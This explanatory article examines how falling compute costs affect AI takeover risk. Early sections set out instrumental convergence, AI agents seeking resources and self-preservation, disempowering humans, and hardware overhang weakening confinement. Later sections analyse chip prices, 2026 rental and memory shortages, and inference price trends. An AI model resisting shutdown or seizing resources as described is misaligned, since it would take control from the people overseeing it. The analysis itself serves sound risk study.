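# Cheap computation and the risk from optimising agents: how falling compute costs affect AI takeover scenarios

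## Background: the hardware argument for AI risk

One of the oldest arguments about the danger of artificial intelligence (AI) starts from the price of computation, which has fallen for more than a century. As computers get cheaper, more people can afford to build powerful AI systems. They also need to understand less of what they build, since a fast machine can find by trial and error what a programmer would otherwise have to work out. If some of those systems effectively pursue objectives that conflict with what people want, people could lose control of them. Several computer scientists argued in the 1980s and 1990s that cheap computers would bring human-level AI, and *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), examined how faster progress in hardware would affect the risk.

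### Measuring computation

Engineers measure computation, or compute, in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication, and a chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second, written FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP/s at the low precision that is sufficient for AI training. A person doing one operation per second would need more than thirty million years to do what an H100 does in one second.

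Price-performance is the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys. An H100 bought for $30,000 provides about 33 billion FLOP/s per dollar. The figure depends heavily on the numerical precision used and the costs included. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts peak speed at 32-bit precision, at which the same chip is only about a fifteenth as fast because longer numbers take more work to multiply. The chart includes the purchase price but not electricity, cooling or buildings.

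AI developers use computation at two stages. Training compute is the computation they use once to create a model, by adjusting its parameters (internal numbers) over a vast body of examples. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take a single H100 about three hundred years at full speed, or a thousand of them four months. Inference compute is the computation they use each time the finished model runs. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, so a page of text takes a little over 10¹⁴ FLOP, or less than a fifth of a second on an H100 at full speed. The training run uses as much computation as writing about 70 billion pages.

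Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from that progress since a base year. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a hundred chips today can train a model that would have needed nine hundred of the same chips two years ago.

### Optimisers, agents and takeover

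An optimiser is a process that searches many possibilities for those that score highest on some measure. For example, a route planner compares routes by travel time, and a chess program compares sequences of moves by the positions they lead to. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reports that Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second and looked fourteen half-moves ahead on average. Deep Blue threatened nobody despite this much optimisation, because it searched only over moves on a chessboard. Its search did not cover Kasparov's health or the building's power supply, though both could affect who won.

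An optimising agent chooses actions in the world to bring about outcomes that score highly on its objective. If a search like Deep Blue's had a model of the world instead of the chessboard, and could act on what it found, it would take its own power supply into account when planning. The boundary between agents and other systems isn't sharp. A language model that answers a question is hard to classify, but the same model running in a loop, with a web browser, a bank account and a task to finish, is an agent for most purposes.

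Suppose an agent's objective is to prove as many theorems as possible. It can prove more with more computers, it can buy computers with money, and it can't prove any more theorems if someone switches it off. The same reasoning applies if the objective is to deliver parcels or increase a company's profit. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. His list of subgoals useful to very different agents includes acquiring resources, preserving oneself and keeping one's goals unchanged. Power-seeking can arise from ordinary planning, even if, as a common objection holds, the hunger for power comes from natural selection and engineers have no reason to build it in. The argument does require that the agent plans far ahead and that more resources keep helping it achieve its objective. An agent whose only task is to deliver one parcel by noon has much less to gain from a data centre.

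Humans own most resources and can shut AI systems down, so a capable enough ambitious agent might achieve its objective better by disempowering humans. AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether suddenly or gradually.

### The argument from cheap hardware

The early hardware argument was a forecast of when human-level AI would arrive and had little to do with takeover. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) later summarised it as two premises and a conclusion in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. The first premise is that hardware will keep improving exponentially, making processing power beyond the human brain's cheap within several decades. The second is that programmers will probably produce software for human-level AI within about two decades after that. The conclusion is that human-level AI will probably exist before 2060.

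The first premise requires an estimate of the brain's computing speed. The roboticist Moravec based his on the retina, because robot vision programs already did part of its job. Those programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement in a video image. The retina does this at about a million points, ten times a second, which is equivalent to a billion instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so Moravec put its speed at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030. The fastest gaming graphics cards did about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 2025 and sold for around $2,000, so his hardware forecast was close if a FLOP counts as an instruction.

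Moravec's cross-check against chess is weaker. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain, and the machine played about as well as Kasparov. Moravec took this as support for his estimate because Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. Nobody had measured that efficiency, and if it were one thousandth, the estimate for the brain would be about thirty times higher.

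Other estimates differed by far more than that. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, describes a 1992 workshop where a minority thought the largest computers of the day were within three orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute much more than people assumed, so computers might be as much as ten orders of magnitude short. If computing power doubles every one to two years, it takes about 23 to 46 years to grow by the seven orders of magnitude that separate those views. Vinge still relied largely on the hardware trend, and wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

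Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, added a feedback loop. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, artificial members included, with the human community counting as 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, starting at 1, and let *R* be the yearly spending on artificial researchers, in units where *R* = 1 buys the equivalent of the whole human community each year at starting prices. Then:

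d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*, with *A* = (ln 2)/4

In the first equation, spending adds researchers at a rate that depends on how cheap computing is. In the second, researchers make computing cheaper, and *A* is set so that the human community alone doubles *x* every four years. Together they give d*c*/d*t* = *R* + *A*(*c*² − 1)/2. Because the growth rate of *c* rises with *c*², *c* reaches infinity in a finite time. This takes 4.6 years for *R* = 1, 11.1 years for *R* = 0.1 and 21.5 years for *R* = 0.01, so cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the runaway by only about seventeen years.

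Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that the equations break down at some point before it, and claimed only that growth would reach a factor of at least 100 within the eleven years. The second equation is the doubtful one, because it assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of hardware improvement, even after earlier researchers have made the easy improvements.

### Where the software comes from

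The standard objection is that a computer as fast as a brain does nothing brain-like without the right program, and no trend line for chips will tell anyone when that program will exist. All three early writers saw the difficulty. Solomonoff thought the worst bottleneck was a general theory of problem solving, which might take anything from 1 to 50 years. Vinge expected the software to involve many false starts, and concluded that AI would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. (Shulman and Sandberg's paper is about that case, in which the breakthrough comes late and finds plenty of hardware waiting.)

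Moravec was the most confident that software would follow hardware. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) argued from the history of the field that growth in computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers, short of money, kept using machines that ran about a million instructions per second. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, and programs began to read print and recognise speech. Chess was the exception, because its prestige led computer companies to contribute their best machines throughout the lean decades, and chess programs kept improving. This evidence is suggestive, but chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes it unusually easy to turn speed into skill, and Moravec grants that a handful of good ideas also helped.

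A smaller observation in the same article bears more directly on the objection. When ordinary computers ran ten million instructions per second, programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above a hundred million, the programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples, so extra computing power replaced some of the programmers' work.

In the limit, more computing power can replace any further insight. Writing in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom pointed to AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that would be superintelligent if someone could run it. Running it would take no further insight, only a physically impossible amount of computing power. Bostrom also expected that it would destroy the world. There is a range of trades between that extreme and the hand-made letter detectors. *Superintelligence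 27*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes them as curves on a graph of hardware against software, with each curve joining the combinations that play the board game Go equally well. The objection then depends on the slope of those curves, which shows how much extra hardware makes up for a given lack of insight. None of the early writers had measured that slope.

### Bostrom on faster hardware

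In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom made the hardware case himself, arguing that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. In his 2014 book, he asked whether hardware progress was desirable. Chapter 14 examines how it affects existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

Faster computers make machine intelligence easier to create, so it arrives sooner and people have less time to solve what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how to control what a superintelligence would do. He thinks this is probably bad, but not certainly, because a superintelligence that turned out well could remove other existential risks. The higher those risks are, the more dangerous it is to delay superintelligence.

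More hardware also lets less skilled programmers build a "seed AI", a first system capable of improving itself. Cheap computing favours brute-force methods too, in which a program generates candidates, tests them and discards most of them, and the people running it need not know why the survivors work. Bostrom concludes only that, if such methods produce messier designs that are harder to control, faster computers also raise the risk in this way.

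Programmers need time to get the most out of any generation of machines. When hardware improves quickly, they spend fewer working hours on each generation before the next one arrives, so they are more likely to find a successful approach only once machines are well beyond the minimum needed to run it. This creates a hardware overhang, in which a new AI system could immediately use far more existing hardware than one copy needs. Progress from roughly human ability to superintelligence would then be faster and leave people less time to react. Confining the system to a few processors would also protect people less, because each processor would do more.

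This effect depends on how fast hardware improves, so a slowdown in chip progress would lessen it. A slowdown would not change how far brute force can substitute for understanding, which depends on how much hardware there is.

Finally, an overhang narrows the gap between large and small projects, because being able to afford more powerful computers matters less. Bostrom thinks this may add to the risk if large projects are more likely to solve the control problem and to have acceptable aims, though he offers no evidence that they are.

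Bostrom also sees one benefit, which is that a faster transition makes a "singleton" more likely, meaning a single power able to settle the world's coordination problems. If several rival powers emerged instead, they might fail catastrophically to coordinate, and avoiding that could be worth a greater risk during the transition. He still tentatively judges faster hardware progress undesirable on balance, giving future people the same weight as present ones. For someone who cares only about people who are alive now or will exist in any case, he thinks faster progress is probably desirable, because nearly everyone now living will be dead within a century unless some radical technology prevents it. He also doubts that anyone has much influence over the pace of hardware progress, and recommends putting the effort elsewhere.

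*Superintelligence 27* reports Kenzi Amodei's disagreement about how safe it is to wait. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and have found no sign of another civilisation, so some step between a star and a civilisation that colonises space must be extremely hard. If that step still lies ahead of humanity, a runaway AI is a poor candidate for it, since an AI that took over would presumably spread visibly through space. Other dangers then deserve more weight, and so does the case for moving quickly. The argument is fragile because it relies on a disputed way of reasoning from one's own existence and because, as one reader of the post pointed out, an AI could destroy its makers and then not spread through space.

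### What makes effective compute grow

"Hardware progress" in these writings mostly means that a dollar buys more computation. Moravec wrote that the largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of the brain estimate, but that AI research would have to wait for prices to fall, because nobody would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when millions of people were available. Instead, companies have since spent several times that sum on single training runs. According to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks these trends, training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by only 49 per cent a year since 2023.

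Keeping the causes apart takes one line of arithmetic:

**growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × algorithmic progress (× longer training runs)**

Physical compute is dollars of hardware, times FLOP/s per dollar, times the seconds for which the hardware runs, provided that developers keep using the same fraction of their chips' peak speed. Algorithmic progress then converts physical compute into effective compute. The running time is in brackets because whether it counts separately depends on what "spending" means. If spending means the value of the chips a developer uses, a longer run adds compute without adding spending. If it means the total bill for renting them, the bill already includes the extra time.

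For the algorithmic factor, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three estimates, which range from about 2.8-fold to 4-fold a year. One of them, roughly threefold, comes from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which took the fall in the price of reaching a given benchmark score and removed the part due to falling hardware prices. With threefold algorithmic progress, effective compute grows about fifteenfold a year. Hardware price-performance contributes a factor of about 1.5, better methods 3, and bigger budgets and longer runs the remaining 3.4. On a logarithmic scale, where the factors add, cheaper chips account for about 15 per cent of the growth. The estimates cover somewhat different years, so the split is rough, but no plausible correction would make chip prices the main driver.

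The split matters for Bostrom's point about small projects. A group with a fixed budget benefits from cheaper chips and, if it can learn of them, from better methods, so its effective compute grows about 4.5-fold a year. It can quite soon achieve results that were out of its reach. But the leading developers' effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, so the ratio of their effective compute to the group's more than triples each year.

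## The price of computation

The hardware factor of about 1.5 a year in that sum is based on the purchase price of new AI chips. A small group is more likely to rent, and rents rose steeply in 2026. An hour on an H100 cost more that October than a year earlier, so a group with a fixed budget could afford less computation. Hardware was still getting cheaper by the usual measure, purchase price, and Nvidia's newest chips of late 2025 did more than twice as much arithmetic per dollar.

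### Three prices

Most published trends in the price of computation use purchase price per unit of peak performance, because both numbers are fairly easy to find. Peak performance is the speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet, which assumes every arithmetic unit is busy.

The rental price is what a customer pays to use one chip for one hour. It covers a share of the server, the network, the building and the electricity, along with the owner's interest payments and profit. It also rises when chips are scarce, even if the chip itself hasn't changed.

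What a developer finally cares about is the cost per useful operation:

**cost per useful FLOP = rent per hour ÷ (peak FLOP/s × 3,600 × utilisation)**

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chip reaches on the job, and 40 per cent is a reasonable figure for a large training run. At that utilisation and a price of $1.70 an hour, a dollar buys about 8.5 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP on an H100. If better software raised utilisation to 50 per cent, a dollar would buy a quarter more, with the other two prices unchanged.

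Utilisation can be far lower when a trained model generates text, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory for each token. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so fetching a one-byte parameter takes roughly 150 times as long as the two operations that use it. The arithmetic units therefore sit idle most of the time unless the chip generates text for many users at once and uses each fetched parameter for all of them.

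The price of computation depends more on servers than on electricity. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and servers account for 60 per cent of the total cost of ownership. Doubling the operating costs would raise that total much less than a large rise in the price of servers would.

### What a dollar of hardware buys

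Epoch AI based its figure of 49 per cent a year on the sales and prices of 24 AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it computed:

**performance per dollar = Σ(performance × units sold) ÷ Σ(price × units sold)**

Prices are in constant 2025 dollars. The average gives the most weight to the chips buyers spend the most on, so it reflects what they got for their money rather than the best deal on the market. Performance is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so it doesn't increase when a chip doubles its speed only by halving the length of its numbers.

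An exponential curve fitted to the twelve quarters gives a doubling time of 1.7 years for performance per dollar, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.4 to 2.3. Growth was very uneven. Performance per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as buyers moved from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, to its successor, Blackwell. Comparing only the first quarter with the last gives growth of about 40 per cent a year, instead of the fitted curve's 49. Because the data include only one change of generation, the estimated rate depends a good deal on the method used.

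Individual chips get cheaper slowly. Epoch AI's price for the H100 falls only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, and nearly all the improvement in performance per dollar comes from new designs. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times the 2016 launch price of Nvidia's P100 after inflation, but it is roughly 200 times as fast, so it offers 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is also a gain of about 49 per cent a year. The Blackwell jump therefore looks like a continuation of the earlier trend and gives little reason to think that progress has sped up.

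Other estimates show slower progress. In 2022, Epoch AI found a doubling time of 2.46 years across 470 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) and considered anything below two years implausible. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers only the chips Nvidia made for data centres from 2007 to 2025.

| Estimate | Chips | Number format | Growth per dollar, per year | Doubling time |
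|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, weighted by spending | Adjusted for length | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre chips | 16-bit | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-centre chips | 32-bit | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit | 33% | 2.46 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 26 of those GPUs used in AI research | 32-bit | 40% | 2.07 years |
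| Epoch AI, 2022 | Best value in each month | 32-bit | 26% | 2.95 years |

Number format explains part of the spread. AI programs can work with imprecise numbers, so Nvidia added support for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016 and special units for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) in 2017. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the two changes together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Only people who could use 16-bit numbers benefited. For scientists who need 64-bit precision, Nvidia's fastest chip dates from 2022, and later ones are slower.

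The numbers can't keep getting shorter for long, since they have already gone from 32 bits to 4 and few halvings are left. Epoch AI's adjustment for length removes most, but not all, of the gain from shorter numbers. Nvidia's B300, from the same family as the GB300, is about 3.1 times as fast at four bits as at eight. After the adjustment, it would still score some 55 per cent higher at four bits, but a developer whose model needs eight would get none of that gain.

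The choice of chips matters about as much. The 2022 dataset gave a rarely bought gaming card the same weight as a bestseller. Weighting chips by spending fixes that, but the average then also rises when buyers switch to better existing chips. In early 2025 about a tenth of the spending went on the H20, a weak chip that Nvidia designed for China under American export rules. By the end of the year those sales had stopped, which raised the average by several per cent without any chip getting better. Epoch AI suspected a similar effect in its 2022 figures for AI research chips, where laboratories had been moving to better ones.

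All these estimates use peak arithmetic speed, but memory has improved far more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity per dollar grew by 9 per cent a year and memory bandwidth per dollar, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, by 7.8 per cent. Compounded over eighteen years, the annual growth rates give a gain per dollar of about 470-fold in 16-bit arithmetic but less than fourfold in bandwidth. For jobs limited by memory speed, the price of computation has therefore fallen much less than the price of peak arithmetic.

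Epoch AI's series also leaves out the cost of the server around the chip, and it values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, a price no outside customer could get. Its most important limitation is that it stops at the end of 2025 and so misses what came next.

### Rents in 2026

Cloud companies buy AI chips in bulk and rent them out, mostly on contracts of six months or longer. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose almost 40 per cent to $2.35 by March 2026. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, surveys more than a hundred providers and customers each month and checks their answers against actual deals. It also arranges some rentals and sells price data, so it has a financial interest in the market, but everyone else who tracked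 rental prices in 2026 also saw them rise.

The increase reversed part of a long decline. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 in the first half of 2023 and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025. By April 2026 they had risen to $2.10 to $2.70, about the level of spring 2024, so two years of hardware progress had not made the same chip cheaper to rent.

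SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index that gives more weight to the largest cloud companies. It hardly moved, from $2.84 in October 2025 to $2.80 the following March, probably because providers seldom change their prices for on-demand rental, which is by the hour and without a contract. When demand jumps, providers run out of chips before they raise prices. On-demand H100s had sold out by February, so customers without one couldn't rent one at the listed price.

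Later figures all show rents rising, but by different amounts. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) reports figures from the firm Silicon Data, in which H100 rents rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by August, and rents for the newer B200 rose from just under $5 to between $5.50 and $5.80. In October, Asianet Newsable reported figures that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had taken from another tracker, Ornn Data, showing that rents since January had risen 35 per cent for the H100, 120 per cent for the B200 and 160 per cent for the H200. The wide gap between the two B200 increases probably reflects different kinds of contract as well as two more months of rises. Measures of H100 rents also differed within a single week. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compared that mid-October index of completed rentals with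 advertised on-demand rates, whose median was $3.53.

Providers have also announced price increases. CoreWeave, one of the largest firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, raised its prices by 25 per cent in July and by another 10 per cent later in the quarter, according to IBTimes Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) reports that its competitor Nebius raised the on-demand price of an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October.

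These are prices for new customers. Customers who signed fixed-price contracts earlier keep paying the old rate until their contracts end, so the average price rises more slowly than the price for new customers. Jim Chanos, an investor who was betting against CoreWeave's shares, pointed out that its revenue per megawatt of active power had fallen over the year, and these older contracts may be why.

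Switching to a newer chip only partly offset the rise in rental prices. A B200 has about 2.25 times the peak 16-bit speed of an H100. At Silicon Data's prices, a dollar bought about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP at peak speed on an H100 in January. In August it bought 1.2 × 10¹⁸ on an H100 and 1.4 × 10¹⁸ on a B200. The B200 figure was still about a fifth lower than the H100 figure for January.

The cost of useful output may still have fallen for customers who could get the newest systems. According to SemiAnalysis, Blackwell chips in 2026 produced up to 30 times as many tokens per second on leading models as Hopper chips had a year earlier, though part of that gain came from better software. CoreWeave (2026) reported that its first customer workload on Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, produced 4.8 times as many tokens per second as on a comparable Blackwell system. This result covers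 only one workload, and CoreWeave, which has Rubin capacity to sell, gave no price. If the Rubin system rents for less than 4.8 times as much as the Blackwell one, that customer's cost per token fell even though the price of a chip-hour rose.

### The cost of a training run

Take a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation:

**10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 7 million chip-hours**

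That is 10,000 chips for a month, or 800 for a year. Its cost has followed the rents down and up again.

| Date | Price used | Per chip-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | One-year contract, middle of SemiAnalysis range | $3.05 | $21 million |
| October 2025 | One-year contract, SemiAnalysis | $1.70 | $12 million |
| March 2026 | One-year contract, SemiAnalysis | $2.35 | $16.5 million |
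| October 2026 | Completed rentals, EconoTimes | $2.74 | $19 million |

The last row uses a different index, so the change from March to October is only approximate. Utilisation matters nearly as much as the market. At 30 per cent utilisation instead of 40, the March figure would be $22 million.

This calculation leaves out a lot, first of all the contract terms. The prices in the middle two rows are for customers who commit to a full year and usually pay a quarter in advance. A developer who wants to finish in a month therefore has to rent 10,000 chips for twelve months, which costs about $206 million at the March price, and find other work for them afterwards. The $16.5 million is a fair cost for the run only if that other work is worth paying for. The developer could instead rent 800 chips and wait a year for the model.

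The rental price includes electricity, but the estimate leaves out salaries, data, the smaller experiments before the main run, attempts that fail partway, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful product, and the inference compute to serve it. The estimate also assumes a fixed number of FLOP, while better methods keep reducing the number needed for a given ability.

### The memory shortage

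Much of the 2026 price rise comes from memory chips. AI chips need a lot of very fast memory, which made up 63 per cent of the cost of an AI chip's components by May 2026, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Manufacturers have shifted production towards this memory, leaving less for other buyers, and ordinary server memory has become scarce as well. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI server buyers face surprise price hikes after signing contracts* cites a forecast by the market tracker TrendForce that the contract price of server memory would rise about 270 per cent in 2026.

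Higher memory prices soon raised the price of complete machines. Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Supermicro asked customers for more money months after signing contracts, in some cases up to 45 per cent more. TechRadar's *AI server giants including HPE, Dell and more are reportedly hiking prices* puts the typical rise for servers with GPUs at 20 to 30 per cent or more. Servers without GPUs at least tripled in price, because memory is a larger part of their cost. These figures come from anonymous buyers. A firmer figure comes from a lawsuit in Ireland, in which the trading firm XTX alleges that Dell asked for an extra $62 million to $70 million on a $549 million order, or 11 to 13 per cent. Dell contests the claim. Nvidia told its largest customers in August that servers with its chips would cost over 15 per cent more from early 2027, according to *Nvidia AI server prices are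 rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Even single chips rose in price. The New Indian Express found Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell workstation chip, listed at $16,000, up from about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025, which cut its peak performance per dollar by nearly half. Epoch AI's method gives most chips one price for their whole life, so its estimates would not reflect such a change.

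More expensive servers also raise the price of renting chips. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers raised prices in early 2026 by more than their own costs had risen. Some cloud companies then postponed or abandoned new data centres because the expected profit no longer justified the investment. As a result, fewer chips reached the rental market while demand was surging.

### Shortage or break in the trend

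If the amount of computation a fixed sum buys grows by 49 per cent a year, a one-off rise of 15 per cent in hardware prices sets the trend back about four months. A rise of 30 per cent sets it back eight months, and 45 per cent eleven. The trend would end only if prices for the same performance kept rising at similar rates every year, or if new chips stopped improving.

The rise in rents looks much more like the result of a shortage than of a technical slowdown. CoreWeave reported that rents for its Hopper chips and older Ampere chips rose 30 to 50 per cent in one quarter (Gulf News, *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast*, 2026). The owners had bought most of those chips years earlier, so the cost of making them can't explain the increase. During a similar shortage in 2023, providers pushed customers into three- to five-year commitments at more than $4 an hour. About a year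 later, the asking price for such commitments had dropped to around $2.85, according to Latent Space's *$2 H100s*.

Demand may stay ahead of supply for longer this time. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If AI earns its users several times what it costs them, as SemiAnalysis argues, they will pay much more before they cut back. For a small group, years of scarcity would look much like a halt in hardware progress. The New Indian Express notes that large companies can secure chips through long-term agreements, while start-ups have less bargaining power.

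Memory is more likely to cause a real break in the trend. It is the largest component cost of an AI chip, and its performance per dollar was already improving slowly before the shortage. If it stays expensive, faster arithmetic units will lower the total cost by less with each generation. Forecasts of when the shortage will end range from 2027 to 2030. Kim Dong-won of KB Securities, a Korean brokerage, expects demand for DRAM, the standard type of working memory, to grow 25 per cent in 2027 and supply to grow only 18 per cent. The longest forecasts come from the memory makers Micron and SK, which benefit when customers hurry to sign contracts. Many past memory shortages have ended in gluts.

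Rents for old chips should fall as cloud companies install the Blackwell and Rubin systems already on order. SemiAnalysis is tracking these rents, the supply of chips and memory, and the revenue of AI companies. Falling rents would be good evidence that the shortage was temporary only if that revenue were still growing, since a collapse in demand would also lower rents. Memory prices should drop once new factories open. If they stay high after supply has caught up, the cost of making memory has probably risen permanently.

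The most direct test of whether the trend is continuing is Rubin's price per unit of performance. If performance per dollar grows 49 per cent a year, a generation that arrives two years after Blackwell should offer about 2.2 times as much. The comparison has to use the same number format and the price of the whole server, because a chip that reaches that figure only at four bits, or only when the price excludes memory, hasn't kept up with the trend.

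## The price of a fixed level of AI ability

In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 correctly answered 33 per cent of GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 got 53 per cent right for $0.12 per million tokens, according to Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*. The price of matching GPT-4 on this test had fallen about 300-fold in 21 months. Over roughly the same period, the purchase price of an H100 fell by 13 per cent.

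Chips are only one part of the cost of an answer:

**price of an answer = tokens written × FLOP per token × cost per FLOP × seller's mark-up**

Cheaper chips lower the cost per FLOP. Better training lets a small model do what once required a large one, so each token needs fewer FLOP, and a model that reasons more directly also writes fewer tokens. Competition reduces the mark-up. These four factors multiply, so halving each one makes an answer sixteen times cheaper. Developers of the best models put these savings into larger models and longer reasoning, and then spend more on top, so the best available answer keeps getting more expensive.

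### The price of a benchmark score

*The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and colleagues, calculates the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. The prices are those the website Artificial Analysis listed between April 2024 and November 2025, recovered from the Internet Archive. The token counts come from Epoch AI and cover three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs to fix. GPQA Diamond had the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models, and SWE-bench the least, with 21 prices for 19 models.

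They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

**log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time**

The logit, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the price falls among models with the same score. The main results leave out any model that had a lower score and a higher price than an earlier one, because a buyer looking for value would have no reason to choose it.

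On this basis, the price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on the mathematics test. The estimate for SWE-bench is 4.7-fold, but its 90 per cent interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the price there may not have fallen at all.

Gundlach and colleagues repeated the calculation for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, to separate the effect of better technology on prices from that of competition. Several companies usually sell access to the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the model costs to run. A fall in its price should therefore mostly reflect better technology. Dividing that fall by the improvement in hardware gives the part due to better algorithms.

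| Yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Competition (all models ÷ open-weight models) | 1.15-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Algorithms (what remains) | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

Using Epoch AI's newer hardware estimate of 49 per cent a year would lower the algorithmic factor only slightly, to about 3.1. The choice of models matters far more. Across all open-weight models, not just the cheapest at each score, the price of a GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than it should have fallen from hardware improvements alone. The threefold rate therefore applies only to the cheapest model at each score, and even that rate has a 90 per cent interval of about 1.5 to 7. Prices also fell much faster for high scores, at 31-fold a year in the top band of GPQA Diamond scores compared with 1.7-fold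 in the bottom band.

The study ends just as chip rents begin to rise. If rents rise 40 per cent in a year while algorithms become three times as efficient, achieving the same score still costs less than half as much at the end of the year. In September 2026, in the middle of the shortage, Epoch AI estimated the overall fall in AI's price at 13-fold a year.

### Why earlier estimates were higher

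Ben Cottier and others at Epoch AI earlier estimated that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, and 40-fold a year for GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond. They measured the price per token, which Gundlach and colleagues think is one reason for the gap. Reasoning models write long working notes before they answer. If the price per token falls tenfold but the model writes five times as many tokens, the price of an answer only halves.

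The price per token can also hide progress. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* estimates that the cost of reaching that score fell to about a third over those eight months. Since the number of tokens fell more than eightfold, each token had become nearly three times as expensive.

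Gundlach and colleagues also had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, so one unusually cheap model has less effect on their trend. They also suggest that Cottier's data include an early period of exceptionally fast price decline. This explanation is weaker, because Cottier's steepest falls came in the last year of that data, and both studies cover much of that year.

### Why the best model costs more

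While the price of a fixed score fell, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. This range is rough because only five to seven models set records on each benchmark. If inference gets ten times cheaper but the next record needs a hundred times as much inference, the record costs ten times more. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running its o3 model at a high setting on the reasoning test ARC-AGI in 2024.

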